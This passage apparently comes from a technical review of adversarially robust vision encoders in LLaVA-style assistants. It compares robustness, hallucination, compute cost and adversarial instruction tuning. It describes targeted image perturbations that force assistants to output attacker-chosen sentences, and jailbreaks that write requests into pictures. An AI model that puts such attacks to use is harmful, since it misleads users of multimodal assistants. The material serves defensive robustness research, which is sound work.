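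Malik and colleagues also conclude from the results for ViT-B/16 (AT) that training on images with captions is the critical factor, and that scale without text is not enough. Their comparison can't establish this, because ViT-B/16 (AT) was trained without captions and also at a smaller scale. Separating the two factors would require a large robust encoder trained on a billion images without captions.

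### Results under the multi-stage attack

The table gives average scores from the 2026 study, with the attack at 8/255. The caption average covers COCO and Flickr30k, and the question average covers VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA and VizWiz.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
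| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L scores more than three times as high as FARE⁴ when captioning attacked images and 8.5 points higher on clean ones. Under attack, it keeps 43% of its clean captioning score, compared with 15% for FARE⁴. Longer training on more varied images improves both robustness and clean performance, so the trade-off between them seen in the encoder swap is not inevitable for an encoder of this size.

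The larger AdvXLCLIP-H averages 100.0 on clean captions, practically the same as CLIP, and 44.2 under attack. AdvXL-H is the same encoder with the ImageNet training stage added, which lowers the clean caption average by 17 points and the attacked average by 11. The added stage also lowers accuracy on clean TextVQA images from 42.3% to 21.0%.

This helps explain why LLaVA reads text in images badly with FARE⁴. AdvXLCLIP-L answers 39.0% of clean TextVQA questions correctly, close to CLIP's 42.9% and well above FARE⁴'s 31.0%, so an encoder can resist attacks and still read fairly well. Fine-tuning on ImageNet probably causes much of the loss in reading accuracy. But FARE doesn't use ImageNet's labels, so its training may do less damage than AdvXL's second stage.

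### Separating the encoder from the retraining

The table would overstate the benefit of AdvXLCLIP-L if Malik and colleagues had retrained LLaVA around it but only swapped in FARE⁴, and their paper is ambiguous about this. The main text describes the comparison as "under standard two-stage LLaVA training", which implies that they retrained every assistant. The abstract describes the same 28-point lead as a gain over "plug-and-play baselines", which implies that they only swapped in the baseline encoders. The first reading is more likely because it comes from the description of the experiment itself.

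They certainly retrained the FARE⁴ assistant in the appendix, updating all the weights of the language model. For the main table they used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The next table compares the two versions, again under the multi-stage attack at 8/255.

| Assistant | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
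|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE⁴, main table | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| FARE⁴, fully retrained | 92.7 | 13.6 | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, main table | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Full retraining raises FARE⁴'s clean caption average by 5 points but hardly changes its score under attack. The retrained version is still 28 points behind AdvXLCLIP-L on attacked captions, so the encoder must account for nearly all of the difference in robustness, however the researchers produced the first row.

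Full retraining improves clean captions with CLIP as well as with FARE⁴. CLIP's average rises from 100.3 to 106.2, although LLaVA's standard recipe already suits CLIP. So the language model probably benefits from having more weights to adjust, and there is little sign that it is correcting a mismatch with FARE⁴'s vectors. Sim-CLIP⁴ can't be used as a second check because its scores are the same in both sets of results.

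Developers who want to use AdvXLCLIP-L, the better encoder, still have to retrain the assistant. The encoder's training doesn't tie its patch vectors to CLIP's, so LLaVA's existing connector can't be expected to work with them. For assistants that already use FARE⁴, retraining alone is unlikely to improve robustness.

### Adversarial training of the assistant itself

So far, the connector and language model have been trained only on clean images. Adversarial instruction tuning also attacks the images during LLaVA's second training stage, when the assistant learns from questions and answers. For each example, it runs a short PGD attack through the whole assistant to make the correct answer less likely, then updates the weights so that the assistant gives that answer from the altered image. Malik and colleagues used three PGD steps at 4/255 and kept the encoder frozen.

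With the original CLIP, adversarial training made the assistant worse. Its average on clean captions fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its accuracy on clean questions from 54.5% to 36.5%, while its scores under the multi-stage attack stayed practically zero. Even under a single APGD run at 4/255, its caption average was only 3.3 with adversarial training, compared with 9.6 without it.

A likely reason is that an attack moves the frozen CLIP's vectors so far that they no longer describe the picture. If a photograph of a dog produces vectors like those of a bus, training the language model to answer "dog" teaches it to rely less on the vectors. It may then give common answers and ignore the vectors even when the image is clean.

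AdvXLCLIP-L's vectors still contain much of the information in the original image when it is attacked, so the language model can learn from them. The next table gives the results with this encoder, again for attacks at 8/255.

| Adversarial training of the assistant | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
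| Second stage | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Both stages | 89.3 | 42.0 | 48.8% | 30.7% |

The 1.9-point gain on attacked captions is small and, with 500 images per dataset, could be due to chance. The 4.3-point gain on attacked questions is probably real, because the margin of error for the difference is about 3 points with about 2,000 questions in all, and accuracy rose on all four datasets. These gains come with losses of 4 points on clean captions and 2.5 on clean questions.

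Extending the attacks to the first stage, when only the connector trains, brought no clear benefit. Updating the encoder during the second stage lowered the average caption score under attack to 35.1, or 36.8 with attacks in both stages. Both scores are lower than with no adversarial training of the assistant. Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder's pretrained robustness has to be preserved. A three-step attack on question-and-answer data may be a poor substitute for the varied attacks in the encoder's original training.

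Increasing PGD steps from three to five did not help either. Scores fell slightly, to 42.7 on captions and 29.8% on questions.

### Double Visual Defense

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, also combined adversarial pretraining with adversarial instruction tuning. They trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on DataComp-1B, which contains about a billion web images. Half the captions were the original web texts and half were synthetic descriptions, which tend to be richer. They first trained the text network on clean data, then froze it while training the image network on attacked images. They also added a loss that trained the model to write captions.

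Training used larger images and longer attacks in each successive stage:

1. 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, with two PGD steps at 4/255;
2. 512 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, with three steps at 4/255;
3. 128 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels, with four steps at 8/255.

Small images take little compute to process, so the encoder saw most of its examples in the first stage. Wang and colleagues then built three assistants. ΔLLaVA was trained with ordinary instruction tuning, while Δ²LLaVA⁴ and Δ²LLaVA⁸ were trained with adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 and 8/255. The scores below are for the multi-stage attack.

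| Assistant | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

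ΔLLaVA almost matches the CLIP assistant at captioning clean images and keeps 83% of its clean score under attack at 4/255. The comparison with FARE⁴ isn't entirely fair, because ΔCLIP is a larger network and takes larger images. The last stage of ΔCLIP's training also used attacks at 8/255, which is as strong as any attack in the table and twice the strength used to train FARE⁴.

Adversarial instruction tuning again helps more with questions than with captions. At 8/255, Δ²LLaVA⁸ scores 11.3 points higher than ΔLLaVA on VQAv2 and 4.9 points higher on COCO. On Flickr30k, it scores only 0.4 points higher under attack and 14 points lower on clean images. This may be because instruction tuning consists largely of questions and answers. Alternatively, the language model may learn to guess better when the image is unclear, which would raise accuracy on questions more than caption scores. Testing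 the assistants on the same questions without images would help separate these explanations.

Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial instruction tuning on LLaVA with the original CLIP and report "a completely crashed model", which agrees with the 2026 result. They trained the encoder too, at a twentieth of the base learning rate, so freezing CLIP was probably not the only reason it failed in the 2026 study.

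The two studies got different results from updating a robust encoder. Updating weakened AdvXLCLIP-L, but the Δ² assistants became more robust with an updated encoder. Wang and colleagues' low learning rate may have protected ΔCLIP's earlier training, but they didn't compare their recipe with a frozen encoder, which may have worked even better.

### How the three studies differ

| | *Robust-LLaVA*, 2025 | Malik and colleagues, 2026 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
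|---|---|---|---|
| Main encoder | AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G | AdvXLCLIP-L | ΔCLIP-H |
| ImageNet fine-tuning of the encoder | Yes | No | No |
| Attacks while training the assistant | No | Yes, in one version | Yes, in two versions |
| Encoder during those attacks | – | Frozen in the main version | Updated slowly |

All three used LLaVA-1.5 and the same general attack procedure, but their scores can't be compared directly. For FARE⁴ on COCO at 8/255, Wang and colleagues report 30.4 and Malik and colleagues about 18. They drew different random images and ran FARE⁴ at different resolutions, so it is safer to compare each new encoder with the FARE⁴ result from the same study. On COCO at that budget, ΔLLaVA scores 2.5 times as high as FARE⁴, and in the 2026 study LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-H, an encoder of the same size class, scores 3.2 times as high. Both studies found a large advantage over FARE⁴, but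 these ratios don't establish which new encoder is better.

*Robust-LLaVA* shows that most of this gain doesn't require adversarial training of the assistant. With AdvXL-G and ordinary training, the assistant scored 76.6 on attacked COCO images at 4/255, compared with 35.1 for FARE⁴. Its score on clean images was lower than FARE⁴'s, at 110.4 compared with 117.3. The later switch to AdvXLCLIP-L removed most of that disadvantage by leaving out the ImageNet stage.

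### Targeted attacks that write text into the image

Wang and colleagues repeated the targeted attacks with the six sentences from the original FARE study, using ten images per sentence and 5,000 iterations. The table gives the share of attacks that made the assistant output the target sentence.

| Budget | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA⁴ | Δ²LLaVA⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
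| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 26.7% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

FARE⁴'s rate at 8/255 is one success in 60 attacks. In *Robust-LLaVA*, attacks of 10,000 iterations at the same budget succeeded nine times out of 75 against FARE⁴ and never against AdvXL-G. Both FARE⁴ results are hard to reconcile with the 2026 study's statement that such attacks on FARE⁴ become "largely successful" at 8/255. The numerical results suggest that FARE⁴ begins to fail seriously somewhere between 8/255 and 16/255.

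The new encoders also lead to better captions of attacked images, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. In Wang and colleagues' test at 8/255, FARE⁴ blocked almost every target sentence, but its captions for the attacked images scored only 57.9. ΔLLaVA's captions scored 103.5, so it usually still described the actual picture.

Under targeted attacks at 16/255, ΔLLaVA fails more than half the time, and adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 reduces the failures to two in 60 attacks. Training the assistant on attacked images can therefore help considerably against targeted attacks at large budgets, even though it adds little to caption scores under untargeted attacks.

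Wang and colleagues could make out parts of the target sentence in the images that attacks at 16/255 produced against the Δ² assistants. When the target was "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", fragments of the words appeared in the picture, although the attack only follows the gradient and has no instruction to draw letters.

This is probably because these assistants no longer respond much to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. To make one output a particular sentence, an attacker now has to write that sentence in the image, where the assistant can read it. Something similar may have happened with FARE⁴ at 8/255, when LLaVA described an attacked photograph of a motorcycle as "A Sellwood sign is on the side of the road".

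This is a good sign for robustness, since a person or a text filter can more easily notice an attack that has to draw words. It also shows a limit of this kind of training, because an assistant that reads signs will also read an attacker's text, as in jailbreaks that write requests into pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest training on images with misleading text, but an assistant would have to learn when to disregard text without losing the ability to read it.

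### Object hallucination

The retrained assistants do much better on POPE than LLaVA with FARE⁴. In Wang and colleagues' test, the mean F1 score was 85.9 with CLIP, 84.8 for ΔLLaVA, 83.0 for Δ²LLaVA⁸ and 77.8 with FARE⁴. Malik and colleagues measured 86.4 with CLIP, 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 77.1 with FARE⁴. Adversarial instruction tuning raised AdvXLCLIP-L's score to 84.8 but lowered ΔLLaVA's.

Higher F1 scores don't necessarily mean fewer invented objects. The table shows missed and invented objects for AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G on POPE's adversarial set, calculated using their accuracy figures in the same way as for FARE⁴.

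| Encoder | F1 | Present objects found | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.9 | 80% | 8% |
| FARE⁴ | 75.4 | 66% | 9% |
| AdvXL-H | 79.3 | 77% | 18% |
| AdvXL-G | 79.8 | 78% | 18% |

With the AdvXL encoders, LLaVA identifies almost as many of the objects present as it does with CLIP, which is why they score higher than FARE⁴. But it reports absent objects about twice as often as with CLIP or FARE⁴. On the popular set, the rates are 10% and 11% with the AdvXL encoders and 5% with both CLIP and FARE⁴. If hallucinating means reporting things that aren't there, LLaVA hallucinates more with AdvXL than with FARE⁴, despite the higher score.

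The same may not be true of AdvXLCLIP-L or ΔCLIP, which skipped the ImageNet stage and have higher F1 scores.

### Jailbreaks and damaged images

In the toxicity test with about 1,200 prompts, the assistant with AdvXLCLIP-L gave 217 toxic outputs at an attack budget of 16/255, 272 at 64/255 and 271 at 128/255. These counts are 57, 27 and 355 lower, respectively, than with FARE⁴. Adversarial instruction tuning lowered the three counts by only 10 to 21, which could be due to chance.

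The count of 272 is questionable because *Robust-LLaVA* reports the same total for AdvXL-H, with identical numbers for obscenity, insults, threats and identity attacks. Two different encoders are very unlikely to match in every category, so one of the papers probably attributes the result to the wrong encoder. The test is worth repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

*Robust-LLaVA* reports that the HADES attack succeeds 48.1% of the time with AdvXL-G and 45.4% with AdvXL-H, compared with 55.9% with FARE⁴. The lower rates may partly reflect a poorer ability to read text in images, since both AdvXL encoders do worse than FARE⁴ on clean TextVQA images.

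Adversarial pretraining also reduces the damage from fog, blur and noise, but not to CLIP's level. Across 15 kinds of corruption, AdvXLCLIP-L loses an average of 36% on COCO, compared with 52% for FARE⁴ and 24% for CLIP. It still loses 61% in fog, while CLIP loses 14%. On VQAv2, AdvXLCLIP-L loses an average of 14%, about the same as CLIP.

Unfamiliar image types remain a weakness too. On clean images in Wang and colleagues' classification tests, ΔCLIP identified the car model 91.7% of the time, compared with 79.4% for CLIP, but it classified only 37.8% of EuroSAT's satellite images correctly, compared with 61.4% for CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy on the satellite images fell to 5.0%, below random guessing.

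### Two encoders in one assistant

CLIP captures more detail and AdvXL resists attacks, so using both seems natural. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both encoders, each with its own connector, and retrained the assistant on the combined outputs. The table gives COCO scores for clean images and for images attacked with a single APGD run at 4/255.

| Encoders | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
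| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE⁴ | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 |

Adding CLIP restores the clean score but removes almost all of the protection. With FARE⁴ as the second encoder, the pair is about as robust as FARE⁴ alone, which scores 61.1.

The language model learned to combine the two sets of vectors on ordinary images, where CLIP's are reliable and more informative. It therefore had good reason to depend on them, and no occasion to learn that they can be false. In a simplified case, let a positive total mean that the assistant names the right object, and let the language model give CLIP a weight of 0.7 and AdvXL 0.3. On a clean image, both encoders contribute 1 and the total is 1. An attack changes CLIP's value to −1 and AdvXL's only to 0.8:

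$$0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 0.8 = -0.46$$

The answer is now wrong, although AdvXL has hardly changed. In this example, the assistant would resist the attack only if CLIP's weight were below 0.44, but a weight that low would also lose some of the detail that CLIP was added to provide. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because the gradient passes through both encoders and directs the attack to the more vulnerable one.

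Training the pair on attacked images might make the language model rely less on CLIP when the encoders disagree. However, an attacker with full access could look for image changes that keep the disagreement small. On current evidence, Malik and colleagues' advice to use a single highly robust encoder is sound.

### What the robust encoder costs

Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP for about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Counting the image patches processed during training gives a rough comparison with FARE's compute. Each training image passes through the network once for every PGD step and once more for the update, and larger images have more 14-by-14-pixel patches.

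| Training | Images | Passes per image | Patches per image | Total patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCLIP, first stage | 5.12 billion | 3 | 64 | 983 billion |
| ΔCLIP, second stage | 512 million | 4 | 256 | 524 billion |
| ΔCLIP, third stage | 128 million | 5 | 576 | 369 billion |
| FARE | 2.56 million | 11 | 256 | 7.2 billion |

ΔCLIP's training processes about 260 times as many patches as FARE's, and its network is about twice as large, so it takes roughly 500 times as much compute, not counting the text network and the captioning loss. Since FARE takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP, training ΔCLIP takes about as much compute as training CLIP did.

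The encoder needs to be trained only once, and the AdvXL encoders are public, so a developer who downloads one only has to retrain the assistant. Ordinary retraining of LLaVA-1.5 takes about a day on eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues' adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 took a day and a half on 32 GPUs, or about 1,150 GPU-hours. The GPUs were of different types, but a factor of about six is plausible because adversarial tuning runs five attack steps through the whole assistant for each example before the update.

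The extra compute is easiest to justify for defending against targeted attacks with large perturbation budgets. For general robustness, the public encoder and ordinary retraining give most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute.

### Newer assistants

All but one of these experiments use LLaVA-1.5. In the exception, Malik and colleagues put AdvXLCLIP-L into OpenFlamingo, where it beat both CLIP and FARE⁴ on every task, measured by the average of the clean score and the score under the multi-stage attack at 8/255. So the advantage doesn't depend on LLaVA's way of feeding in images. But OpenFlamingo, like LLaVA-1.5, is a 2023 design with a frozen encoder, and Wang and colleagues leave other architectures to future work.

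The results transfer less easily to assistants that train the encoder together with the language model. A developer could start from AdvXLCLIP-L instead of an ordinary encoder, but later training would change its weights. In LLaVA, updating that encoder during instruction tuning removed a good part of its robustness, even though the training images were attacked. Training on clean images might remove more, since it doesn't reward robustness. Freezing the encoder or giving it a very low learning rate would be a safer starting point, and developers would need to repeat the multi-stage attack after any training stage that updates the encoder.
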